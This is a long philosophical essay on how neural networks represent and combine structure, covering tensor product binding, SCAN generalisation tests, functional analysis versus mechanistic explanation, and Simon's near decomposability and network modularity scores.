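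As evidence for the extra assumption, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite work by Steven Pinker indicating that children never go through a stage where they treat noun phrases differently depending on whether they are subjects or objects. This is evidence that people are systematic from early on, but it doesn't show that a symbolic mind has to be systematic.

The argument may also prove too much, as David Chalmers pointed out in a reply that Russin and colleagues recount. Everyone agrees that a neural network can implement a Classical machine. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks relies on basic features that all networks share, including these implementations, and they never say why the implementations should be exempt. If those features ruled out systematicity, a Classical machine built from a network would not be systematic either. So the argument can apply at most to networks organised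 in certain ways, and to judge a particular network we need to know how it is organised.

### Binding John and Mary to their roles

Connectionists had already tried to give networks structured representations. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) cited many such attempts and concluded that structured representation could not be what divided the two sides. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) made a particularly influential proposal, part of work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

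To represent "John loves Mary", a network must record who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already explained why using one feature for John-as-agent and another for Mary-as-patient fails. If John-as-agent is a primitive feature, it is no more closely related to John-as-patient than to "has a handle", so a network could easily have either John feature without the other.

Another solution is to give each role its own units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of input units for each position. Each position was a role, and the activity in its pool showed which letter filled it. This works, but Smolensky thought it wasted one of the main strengths of networks, that many representations can share the same units. He wanted to distribute the roles as well as their fillers.

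His solution is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in a filler vector by every number in a role vector. In a small example, the fillers are John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1), and the roles are lover = (0.6, 0.8) and beloved = (0.8, −0.6). The roles encode the relation *loves*. Each binding is a grid of four numbers, and adding the two grids gives the representation of the sentence.

| | First row | Second row |
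|---|---|---|
| John bound to lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary bound to beloved | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| John loves Mary (sum) | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |

To find out who the lover is, we multiply each row by the lover vector, number by number, and add the products. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), which is John. The beloved vector gives 3 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 3 and 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1, so the answer is (3, 1), which is Mary.

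The recovery is exact because of how the two roles are related. The lover vector multiplied by itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so John comes through unchanged. Multiplied by the beloved vector, it gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so Mary disappears. Vectors whose product is zero in this sense are orthogonal. In general, if *S* is the sum of all the bindings, then multiplying it by role *r*ⱼ gives

*S* *r*ⱼ = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ · *r*ⱼ),

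where *f*ᵢ is the filler of role *r*ᵢ and the dot stands for multiplying number by number and adding.

"Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors but gives a different grid, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4). The representation therefore encodes who loves whom, which a plain sum of word vectors does not. A mechanism that can bind either person to either role can represent both sentences without a separate feature for John-as-agent.

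If the role vectors aren't orthogonal, retrieving one filler also brings in part of the other. Suppose we keep the lover vector but change beloved to (1, 0). The dot product of the two roles is now 0.6, and "John loves Mary" has the rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6). Retrieving the lover as before gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. If John and Mary were the only candidates, a network might identify the lover as Mary, because (2.8, 2.6) is closer to (3, 1) than to (1, 2).

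We can remove this leakage by reading the grid with a different vector, (0, 1.25). Multiplying each row by this vector gives (1, 2), exactly John, because the vector gives 1 when multiplied by the lover role and 0 when multiplied by the beloved role. Such a vector exists whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. According to Penn in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, orthogonal roles of length 1 suit Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, while roles that are only linearly independent suit Widrow-Hoff learning, which adjusts connections to reduce errors.

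Two dimensions have room for only two independent roles. If we added a third, such as the place where John loves Mary, we could no longer recover every filler exactly. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. A fixed network can represent structures of any size, but represents larger ones less accurately. People's difficulty with deeply nested sentences might have a similar cause, though the resemblance alone is weak evidence.

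Representing nested structures exactly also takes more units. For "Anna believes that John loves Mary", we bind the whole grid to another role, which turns four numbers into eight. If fillers had 100 numbers and roles had 10, one level of binding would take 1,000 numbers, two levels 10,000 and three levels 100,000.

### Are the constituents causes?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products don't have constituents that can cause anything. Whenever a Classical machine has A&B on its tape, it has A on its tape too, and A can affect what happens next. A network that represents "John loves Mary" has only the four activations 3, −1, 2 and 1. None of its units holds part of John's vector by itself. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, renewed the attack after Smolensky announced that vectors encoding Classical trees had solved the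 problem in principle. (A tree, in this sense, is a diagram of how an expression divides into constituents.)

The objection has some force, because the grid can be decomposed in more than one way. We obtained it by adding John as lover to Mary as beloved, but we would get the same grid by binding (3, 2) to the role (1, 0) and (−1, 1) to the role (0, 1), although neither of these fillers represents anyone. The four activations alone give us no reason to prefer the decomposition into John and Mary.

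But the weights in the rest of the network determine how it uses the activations. Suppose one later component reads the grid with the lover vector, and another reads it with the beloved vector. Now replace John with Anna, whose vector is (2, 0), by subtracting John's binding and adding Anna's. The rows become (3.6, −0.2) and (0.8, −0.6), so all four activations have changed. The first component now returns Anna's vector, (2, 0), while the second still returns Mary's, (3, 1). The lover is therefore a cause in this network in the ordinary sense that changing it changes one particular effect and not the other.

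Therefore, whether the constituents of a tensor product representation have causal effects depends on the network that uses it. If the network's later components read the grid along other directions, John and Mary would be only our way of describing the activations. Similarly, the factors of a Gödel code such as 2,250 affect what a machine does only if some process in the machine responds to them.

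Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a theory must show that systematicity follows from the architecture as a matter of law. In their view, a network with tensor products fails this standard because it could just as well represent "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Hadley examines this argument and doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better. Russin and colleagues report that he later observed that the standard is too strict, because a programmer could make a Classical machine unsystematic too. The grammar with one subject and one object confirms this.

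If the constituents do cause behaviour, we might suspect that the network has implemented a Classical machine. In reply, Smolensky accepts that the information often has a useful symbolic description, but he denies that a network must process it by applying symbolic rules one after another. Many units can work on the whole grid at once and satisfy many weak constraints together. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses this separation of levels to argue that connectionists can explain systematic representation without implementing a Classical architecture.

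Few Classical theorists were persuaded. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had given a non-classical explanation. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as Classical. Tensor products are an alternative to a Classical machine if such a machine must literally contain its constituents, but a network that uses them may be a Classical machine of an unfamiliar kind if it is enough for the constituents to be recoverable and affect behaviour.

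### Tests with a missing verb

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument also implies that networks without built-in symbolic structure should fail to combine familiar elements in new ways. In 1998, Gary Marcus gave a related reason to expect this failure, arguing that networks can interpolate among cases like those in their training but can't extrapolate beyond them as people do. Russin (2023) summarises his argument in *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks*.

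In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a test of this prediction called SCAN, which Russin and colleagues describe in their review. A network receives an instruction such as "walk left" and must produce the corresponding actions, TURN_LEFT WALK. A small grammar generates about 20,000 instructions. In the most important version, the training set contains many instructions with "walk", "look" or one other verb, but "jump" only by itself. The network then has to carry out instructions such as "jump twice".

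When Lake and Baroni split the instructions randomly between training and testing, standard networks performed almost perfectly. But the recurrent networks in their study scored about 1.2 per cent when the training set left out the combinations with "jump". Later studies also found large drops for transformers and a less extreme drop for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. People did well on a modified version of the task.

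Both versions of the test use instructions the network has never seen. The random division is easy because the training set contains similar instructions with the same verb. For example, training on "jump left" and "walk left twice" helps a network a lot with "jump left twice". A high score on new examples is therefore weak evidence of compositional generalisation unless we know which combinations were missing from the training set.

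Researchers then found that changing the architecture could remove much of the failure. In 2020, Russin and colleagues divided a recurrent network into two streams. One stream selects which word of the instruction to attend to at each step, and the other translates that word into an action. The first can learn how "twice" works from "walk twice", and the second can learn from "jump" alone that it means JUMP. Together they can handle "jump twice", even though the combination is new. Accuracy rose to 78.4 per cent, and a similar model by another group reached 98.8 per cent with a few small changes, such as added noise.

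These networks contain no explicit symbols, so they are evidence against the claim that compositional generalisation requires explicit symbols. However, their designers chose an architecture that separates structure from content, which is much of what the task requires. Their success therefore doesn't show whether a network could learn this separation. It is also little evidence about harder tasks, since researchers have had difficulty scaling such architectures up to general language modelling.

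### Learning how to combine

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on many small learning problems instead of a single language, a method called metalearning. Each problem consisted of a new instruction to interpret and a few study examples, which were in principle enough to work out the rules of a small grammar. The examples were part of the transformer's input, so it had to use them while its weights stayed fixed. Training adjusted the weights only to make it better at solving problems of this kind.

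The researchers then tested the trained transformer on problems it had not seen before. One such problem might be the earlier puzzle about "dax twice". Its accuracy was nearly perfect. Because the network had no built-in separation of structure from content, this result is stronger evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction than the two-stream models are.

But the transformer failed on kinds of problem that its training had not included. Russin and colleagues describe its success as generalisation at two levels. Within a problem, the test instruction combines words in a way the study examples do not. Across problems, the task is familiar, because training consisted of thousands like it. Russin and colleagues suggest that people might have the same limitation, and that human compositionality might depend on previous experience with similar combinations. They note that people generalise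 better with familiar categories, but it is difficult to establish that any task is entirely new to an adult.

The same idea applies to large language models, which are trained on ordinary text. Predicting the next word may require using a term that the document has just introduced, or a function defined a few lines earlier in a program. Training on such text might therefore teach a network to combine new elements, even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

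The early results depended heavily on how researchers posed the problem. A version of GPT-3, given a few SCAN examples in a standard prompt, scored 16.7 per cent on a compositional test. With prompts that asked for intermediate steps and arranged the examples from easy to hard, it scored 99.7 per cent. In a similar test by Lake and Baroni, GPT-4 scored 58 per cent when the examples were sorted by length. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current systems.

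Some researchers take such sensitivity to prompts as a sign that the model lacks the ability. Russin and colleagues reply that instructions and subject matter strongly affect people's performance too. This is reasonable, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves treated pencil and paper as an aid to an ability that a person already has. But when a model writes intermediate steps, such as the action for "jump" before repeating it, part of the structure is in the text, where the model can read each step as a separate expression. Success then shows that the model *together with its written text* can combine the parts, but not that a single pass through the network can.

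More recent results suggest that some models still have difficulty combining steps without writing them down. The Llama 3 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested often answered each step of a question correctly but got the combined question wrong. These failures resemble the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, in which a network has some abilities but lacks a related one that should come with them. However, the largest model failed much less often than the smallest, which doesn't fit the view that networks either can or cannot combine what they know.

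### From successful behaviour to internal structure

Russin and colleagues conclude that modern networks have plausibly overcome the first half of the dilemma, the claim that networks can't reproduce systematic behaviour. The evidence supports this for some networks on some tasks, which is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. These successes also rule out the simplest non-compositional explanation, that the network is a lookup table of whole training instructions. Such a table would have no entry for "jump twice", so a network that answers correctly must be using something that carries over from other instructions.

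The other half of the dilemma is that a successful network must have implemented a Classical machine. Russin and colleagues accept that this may be true of some networks but deny that success guarantees it. Defining a Classical system as any system that behaves systematically would make the claim true by definition. But the Classical theory would then no longer explain systematic behaviour, because calling a system Classical would only mean that it behaves systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn need a definition that refers to the internal mechanism, and which networks satisfy such a definition is an empirical question.

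One possible answer is eliminativism, the view that units, weights and layers provide all the explanation we need, without symbols or rules. Russin and colleagues think it more likely that successful networks share some features with Classical theories and differ in others. In that case even an implementation could be informative, because it might show that constituents or rules work differently from how Classical theorists imagined. Tensor products, for example, combine recoverable constituents with units that no single constituent occupies.

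Behaviour can rule out some explanations of how a system works, but it often leaves several, as it did with the three adders. If a network always answers "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, it might translate "jump" into JUMP and then repeat the result. Or it might retrieve WALK WALK, the answer to the familiar instruction "walk twice", and replace each WALK with JUMP. Both methods work for every new verb, and both reuse parts of what the network has learned. To tell them apart, we would have to find out whether the network represents WALK while producing the answer, and whether changing that representation changes what the network does.

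## Explaining a capacity by its parts: functional analysis and mechanisms

Both accounts of how a network might carry out "jump twice" divide the ability into simpler ones, such as translating a word or repeating an action, and put them in an order. Philosophers call this functional analysis, and later writers usually start from the version in Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975).

Cummins contrasts functional analysis with explanation by general laws. A cork rises in water because the upward push of the water exceeds the cork's weight, and the laws involved apply to everything. We explain a car factory by listing what each station on the assembly line can do and the order in which the work passes between them, since no law of car-making would explain it. Cummins calls this order a programme, meaning any organisation that you could write down as a flow chart. We explain a capacity by finding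 other capacities that amount to it when exercised according to the programme.

According to Cummins, an analysis explains more when its simpler capacities are less sophisticated than the original capacity and more different from it in kind, and when the programme that organises them is more complex. These three features usually go together, because it takes more organisation to get a sophisticated ability out of very simple ones. His example of a poor analysis explains the throbbing noise of the circulatory system by saying that each part makes its own noise and that the noises combine. This is true, but it explains one noise by others and needs almost no programme. At the other extreme, a computer can solve logic problems although its components only store ones and zeros.

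Cummins concludes that a part has a function only relative to an analysis. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and we normally call pumping its function because pumping helps explain how blood carries food and oxygen around the body.

### Two ways to multiply 47 by 6

Suppose someone works out 47 × 6 using the column method taught in schools. She recalls that 7 × 6 = 42, writes down 2 and carries 4. She then recalls that 4 × 6 = 24, adds the 4 she carried, and writes 28 in front of the 2 to get 282. This analysis divides her ability to multiply into recalling single-digit products, remembering a digit, adding small numbers and writing digits in the right places. The order of the steps also matters, because if she added the carried 4 before multiplying, she would get (4 + 4) × 6 = 48 and answer 482.

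She might instead start from 0 and add 47 six times, passing through 47, 94, 141, 188 and 235. By Cummins's standards this analysis has an advantage, because it explains multiplication entirely by adding and counting, while the column method still relies on single-digit multiplication. But his standards only measure how much an analysis would explain if it were true. We can't tell from them, or from her correct answers, which method she uses.

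Response times can help show which method is in use. In a later paper, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins imagines two multiplying machines. The one that adds repeatedly takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. The one that uses the column method takes about the same time for both, and slows down only when the multiplier has more digits. If our multiplier adds repeatedly, she should take about twice as long for 47 × 6 as for 47 × 3. If she uses columns, any difference should come only from how quickly she recalls the products.

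Her errors on 47 × 6 can also help show which method she uses. If she forgets to carry once, the column method gives 242, while repeated addition gives 272. Losing count by one while adding gives 235 or 329. Someone who uses columns and misremembers 7 × 6 as 48 will answer 288, and will also get 37 × 6 wrong but 43 × 6 right. But a single error is rarely decisive. Repeated addition has four carries from the units column, each worth ten, so someone who forgets all four also gets 242.

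Response times can mislead us too. Cummins imagines a third machine that multiplies efficiently but also calculates how long a repeated adder would take, and delays its answer to match. We might expose it by disabling the delay without disabling the multiplication. With very large numbers, calculating the delay might also take too long for the machine to match the repeated adder's timing.

### From capacities to mechanisms

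A correct analysis of a capacity may tell us little about the system's components. A recipe divides making a cake into steps such as measuring and stirring, but the whole cook performs these steps, not parts of the cook. Cummins makes the same point about his own ability to multiply 27 by 32, which includes the abilities to multiply 2 by 7 and to add 5 and 1. As far as anyone knows, these are not abilities of his components.

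Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, distinguishes the abilities of a whole person from the functional components inside the brain, which psychologists define by what they do, and from the physical structures that carry out those functions. Functional components need not match physical parts one to one. A functional component may be spread across several brain regions, and one physical part may have several functions, as the tongue does in eating, tasting and talking. Atkinson also warns against assuming that every ability has its own component. We can recognise espresso machines and cakes, but we don't have a separate perceptual system for each.

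Still, Cummins accepts that a complete analysis has to end in capacities that we can explain by examining the system itself. Otherwise we have no reason to think that the analysis describes how this particular system has the capacity. A mechanistic explanation meets this demand by identifying the system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Unlike the weight of a pile of sand, a clock's ability to keep time depends on how its parts are arranged.

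In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists look for mechanisms by decomposing what a system does into simpler operations and trying to localise each operation in a part of the system. Bechtel later emphasised recomposition, in which researchers put the parts back together, often in a simulation, to check whether they produce the original behaviour.

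Suppose we want to explain a calculator that multiplies by columns. We decompose its ability into finding products, storing carried digits and adding. To localise the storage, we disconnect a memory cell and find that the calculator now gives 242 for 47 × 6 instead of 282, but still gives 246 for 41 × 6, which is correct. This suggests that the cell holds the digit carried from the units column, since 41 × 6 has no such carry. The error doesn't prove that the calculator uses columns, because one that multiplied by repeated addition would also give 242 if it lost those carries. So we recompose the mechanism by simulating a calculator with only the parts we have found, and compare its answers, response times and intermediate results with those of the real one.

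The battery isn't part of how the calculator multiplies, even though removing it also stops the calculator from multiplying. Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability to distinguish components from such background conditions. A part is a component if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes the part. The memory cell passes, because disconnecting it changes the answer, and asking for 47 × 6 instead of 41 × 6 changes its content from 0 to 4. The battery fails the second half of the test, because it supplies the same voltage for both problems.

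Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that this test is incoherent. Craver had relied on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention changes one thing and affects others only through it. But storing the 4 is part of what the calculator does when it multiplies 47 by 6, so we can't change the multiplication first and let that change cause the storing. Any intervention on the whole also changes at least some of its parts directly, so we can't treat the result as evidence that the whole caused a change in the part.

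Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that the test is a way of gathering evidence about components, not a definition of them. They argued that the cell is a component because it lies on the causal path between the calculator's input and its output. Pressing the keys changes the cell, and changing the cell changes the display, both by ordinary causation. This reply works well for neural networks, because researchers can choose the input, record any activation and overwrite it. But it leaves open how finely to divide the causal path, since half of the memory cell also lies on it.

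### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanisms?

If a complete explanation must identify the parts of a system, functional analysis might be an incomplete mechanistic explanation. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver defended this view in 2011. In a blog post about their paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they describe a mechanism but leave out some of its structure. On this view, adding the missing structure produces a full mechanistic explanation, so psychology and neuroscience describe the same mechanisms.

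The best support for this view comes from models that fit the data without explaining them. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how a nerve cell's membrane conducts electricity at different voltages. They are very useful for prediction, but they don't explain how the membrane lets the current through. Craver argues that a flow chart also fails to explain if its boxes don't correspond to real components. It either redescribes the system's behaviour or gives one way the system might work. For example, a flow chart for repeated addition would fit the answers and response times of Cummins's machine with the artificial delay, but it would be false.

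Daniel Weiskopf disagrees in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), arguing that we can confirm a functional analysis without matching its parts to physical ones. For example, if we explain a child's ability to do division in terms of simpler abilities, such as copying numbers, multiplying and adding, we can look for separate evidence that the child has each of them.

One of his best examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered examples along several dimensions, such as colour and size. An "attentional gate" on each dimension sets its weight, which is how much that dimension counts. Suppose a new fruit matches a remembered cherry in colour but differs from it by 2 in size, and matches a remembered grapefruit in size but differs from it by 2 in colour. If colour has a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5,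 the fruit's distance is 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the cherry and 2 × 1 = 2 from the grapefruit, so the model will tend to classify it with the cherry. If we swap the weights, the model will tend to classify the fruit with the grapefruit.

Weiskopf argues that this explanation can be correct even if the brain has no gate in any particular place. We can detect the effects of attention in how people categorise things, which things they judge similar, and what they fail to notice. We can also change attention by rewarding correct answers, or disrupt it with distractions. The gates therefore meet Craver's own criteria for real parts. They have stable properties, we can detect them in several independent ways and manipulate them, and they play a role in normal functioning.

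A mechanist can reply that the gates are widely distributed parts of a mechanism. Glennan interprets cognitive models in roughly this way. Weiskopf responds that if a part can be a process spread across much of the brain, it is no longer clear what we mean by a mechanism or where one ends and another begins. This part of the dispute is largely about how to use the word "mechanism". Both sides can agree that the gates affect behaviour and that we can test claims about them.

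The mechanists have better evidence from SUSTAIN, a related model that can combine similar examples into clusters. Researchers have proposed that the hippocampus forms new clusters, the perirhinal cortex detects familiar items, and the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. We would expect this if the model were a sketch of a mechanism that neuroscientists could fill in. Weiskopf replies that these regions also have many other functions, and that the proposal doesn't locate the stored memories. So some cognitive models may be sketches of mechanisms, but we can't assume that all of them are.

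Weiskopf is less convincing when he defends components that the modellers know to be fictional. JIM, a model of how people recognise objects, uses special links to make separate units fire at the same time. These links transmit signals infinitely fast, which is physically impossible. Synchronous firing might explain how the brain groups information about an object, but because the links are fictional, the model doesn't explain how the firing becomes synchronous.

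*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* criticises Piccinini and Craver for supporting their claim about what functional analyses *are* by arguing about what they *should* be. Even if more structural detail would improve a functional analysis, it doesn't follow that the analysis described a mechanism all along.

Whether the detail is missing also depends on what we want to explain. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses an example that Lawrence Shapiro used against Piccinini and Craver. In 1969 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer yes as to answer no. If they had stopped at a match, they would have checked an average of three numbers in a list of five when the test number was there, and all five when it was not. Sternberg concluded that they always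 checked the whole list. If this is true, it explains why both answers took equally long, and we don't need to know which neurons did the checking.

But if we want to know everything that a particular person's answer depended on, the neurons belong in the explanation. Rumana therefore thinks that Piccinini and Craver's argument can succeed for individual events, although it fails for generalisations about people whose brains may differ. Rumana suggests another reason to keep functional analysis separate, which is that it refers to tasks. For instance, 242 is wrong if the task is to multiply 47 by 6, but correct if the task is to add 195 to 47. If the task doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, a functional analysis includes something that a description of the mechanism leaves out.

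### Parts of a process and parts of a representation

Functional analyses and mechanistic explanations both divide what a system *does* into parts. The system's representations need not have meaningful parts as well. For example, the adder that begins with *a* + *b* works in two steps, but the sum it passes on contains neither digit.

In the column method, both the process and the representations have parts. The digits of the numeral 282 represent two hundreds, eight tens and two units, and the method works because it can handle each digit separately.

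Weiskopf's examples differ in the same way. ALCOVE processes information in stages, but it has one unit for each remembered example and one for each category. The unit for "cat" has no parts that represent anything. JIM, by contrast, represents objects as arrangements of simple shapes, so it might represent a lamp as a cone above a cylinder. It represents each shape by a combination of attributes, such as whether its axis is straight or curved. When two shapes are present, JIM uses synchronous firing to keep track of which attributes belong to which shape. This serves the same purpose as the tensor products that bind John and Mary to their roles.

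A compositional explanation can therefore be true of a system that has no compositional representations. This matters for the argument from systematicity, because Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that thoughts have constituents, not only that thinking has steps. Even if a language model finds the birth year of a film's director by first identifying the director, we would need separate evidence that its representation of the director contains a representation of the film.

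Processes and representations are not always easy to distinguish. Weiskopf points out that in the brain, anything that might serve as a representation, such as a pattern of electrical spikes, is itself a process. In a trained network, we can distinguish the activations from the fixed weights, but this doesn't fully separate what the network represents from how it processes it, because the weights also store information.

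### Explaining trained networks as mechanisms

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the study of trained networks to the natural sciences, where researchers try to refute their own conjectures about things they did not design.

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that this research ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. Marcin Rabiza has likewise proposed that researchers use decomposition, localisation and recomposition to study deep networks, with neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation as possible components. This strategy doesn't guarantee that researchers will find a separate component for each operation. Bechtel and Richardson themselves observed that a network may perform a complex function without separate parts for the simpler functions we might divide it into.

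Williams and colleagues agree that the field seeks mechanistic explanations, but think researchers have drawn too sharp a contrast between studying a network's mechanisms and studying its behaviour. We need behavioural studies to find out what a mechanism has to explain. Finding this out can be difficult, because many capacities don't have a single correct output for each input. As Cummins points out, good chess players may choose different moves in the same position. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure, which can reveal the algorithm a network uses, much as forgotten carries can reveal how someone multiplies.

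They also clear up an ambiguity in the word "feature". Researchers sometimes use it for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and sometimes for the internal state that represents this property, such as a direction in the network's activations. Philosophers call the property the *content* of a representation and the internal state its *vehicle*. If a network represents the fact that John loves Mary, the content involves John, Mary and a relation between them, but the vehicle may or may not have a part for each.

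Williams and colleagues argue against a single correct decomposition partly by pointing to how biologists use mechanisms. A neuron's firing may be a basic step in an explanation of memory, but a biologist can also explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither explanation makes the other incorrect, and which is more useful depends on our goals. Similarly, we might need one decomposition of a neural network to control its outputs, another to understand how it generalises, and a third to detect deception.

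This affects how we interpret feature splitting. Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. Depending on the settings, they may find one broad feature for punctuation or narrower features for commas and full stops. If Williams and colleagues are right, the broad and narrow features may both be useful descriptions of the same network. Many researchers see splitting as a problem because they assume there is one true list of features.

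Cummins went further in a 1983 passage that Weiskopf quotes, and held that alternative interpretations of the same causal process don't compete, as long as each is systematic. Some cases fit this description. Suppose an electronic component has a high output voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The component computes "and" if high voltage means "true", and "or" if high voltage means "false". Both interpretations are correct, and they agree about what the voltages will be.

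But some decompositions do compete, because they make different predictions about what happens inside the system. If a calculator finds 47 × 6 by repeated addition, it must have an internal state that represents 141 after the third addition. Changing this state to represent 151 should change the final answer to 292. If the calculator uses the column method, it has no such state. Describing the calculator at several levels of detail can be useful, but we still have to find out which method it uses.

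## When a system can be taken apart

When we disconnect a calculator's memory cell to see what it does, we assume that the rest of the calculator works much as before. Assumptions like this are safe for systems that the economist and artificial-intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called nearly decomposable. The parts of such a system interact much more strongly within groups than between them.

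His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that barely insulate. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

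Simon concluded that each group behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and that over long periods the others affect it only through some aggregate, such as their average temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out in temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change.

Simon defined groups by how strongly their members interact, so the members of a group can be far apart. He pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances.

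### Two pairs of units

We can see both conclusions in a system of four units. Units 1 and 2 form one pair, and units 3 and 4 form another. The coupling is 1 inside each pair and *e* between any two units from different pairs. Each unit moves towards every other unit at a speed equal to their coupling times the difference between them, so the first unit's value *x*₁ changes at the rate

d*x*₁/d*t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *e*(*x*₃ − *x*₁) + *e*(*x*₄ − *x*₁).

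Subtracting the corresponding equation for *x*₂ cancels the terms with *x*₃ and *x*₄ and shows that the difference within the pair decays at the rate 2 + 2*e*. Averaging the equations for each pair and subtracting one average from the other shows that the difference between the pairs' averages decays at the rate 4*e*.

When *e* = 0.01, these rates are 2.02 and 0.04, so the difference within a pair shrinks about 50 times as fast as the difference between the pairs. Suppose the first pair starts at 30 and 10 and the second at 14 and 6. After 2 units of time, the first pair is at 19.8 and 19.4 and the second at 10.5 and 10.3. Each pair has settled near its own starting average, 20 for the first and 10 for the second, as if the other pair weren't there. After 50 units of time, the averages are 15.7 and 14.3, which we could have calculated from the starting averages without knowing the individual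 values.

When *e* = 0.01, an experimenter who studied one pair alone would measure a decay rate of 2, only 1 per cent below the true rate in the whole system. When *e* = 1, the experimenter would still measure 2, but the true rate would be 4. The difference between the pairs would also decay at a rate of 4, and units 1 and 2 would belong together no more than units 1 and 3. The pairs are therefore parts of the system when *e* = 0.01, but not when *e* = 1.

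Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but very common in nature. To explain why, he imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and put down their work whenever the phone rings. When Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, combines these into larger assemblies, and combines those into a watch, so he loses only a small part of his work. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that complex things made from stable subassemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

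This argument gives little reason to expect neural networks to be nearly decomposable. Training usually starts with every unit in a layer connected to every unit in the next, and adjusts all the weights together. It doesn't build a network by joining small networks that already work.

### Scoring a network's connections

In a system with thousands of units, we can't see the groups by inspection. Researchers often look for structural modularity, which is the division of a network into groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. A common measure is the score *Q*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the share of connection weight that lies inside groups with the share we would expect if the connections were random:

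*Q* = Σ (*w*/*W* − (*s*/2*W*)²).

The sum runs over the groups. *W* is the total weight of all the connections in the network, *w* is the total weight of the connections inside the group, and *s* is the sum of each unit's connection weights over all the units in the group. Every connection has two ends and so is counted twice, which means the values of *s* for all the groups add up to 2*W*.

Each pair has *w* = 1, and *W* is 2 + 4*e*. Each pair has half of the connection ends, so the second term is always 0.25. When *e* = 0.01, *Q* = 2 × (1/2.04 − 0.25), or about 0.48. When *e* = 1, *Q* = 2 × (1/6 − 0.25), or about −0.17.

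| *e* | Decay rate inside a pair | Decay rate between pairs | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −0.17 |

When all the couplings are equal, *Q* is negative rather than zero because the random comparison allows a unit to connect to itself, which our units don't do. This difference matters much less in large networks.

*Q* also depends on how we group the units. If we wrongly put unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4, the score for *e* = 0.01 falls to −0.49. Researchers therefore search for the grouping with the highest score. This search finds a fairly good grouping even in many random networks, so they also need to compare the highest score with those of random networks.

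*Q* was designed for networks in which a connection's weight shows how strongly two things are related. The weights of a neural network are a poor measure of this. Suppose a unit has an incoming connection of weight 1 from its own group and an outgoing connection of weight 1 to another group. If the unit replaces negative totals with zero, as is common, we can multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10 without changing the network's output. But the connection within the group now has 100 times the weight of the one between groups, so *Q* goes up.

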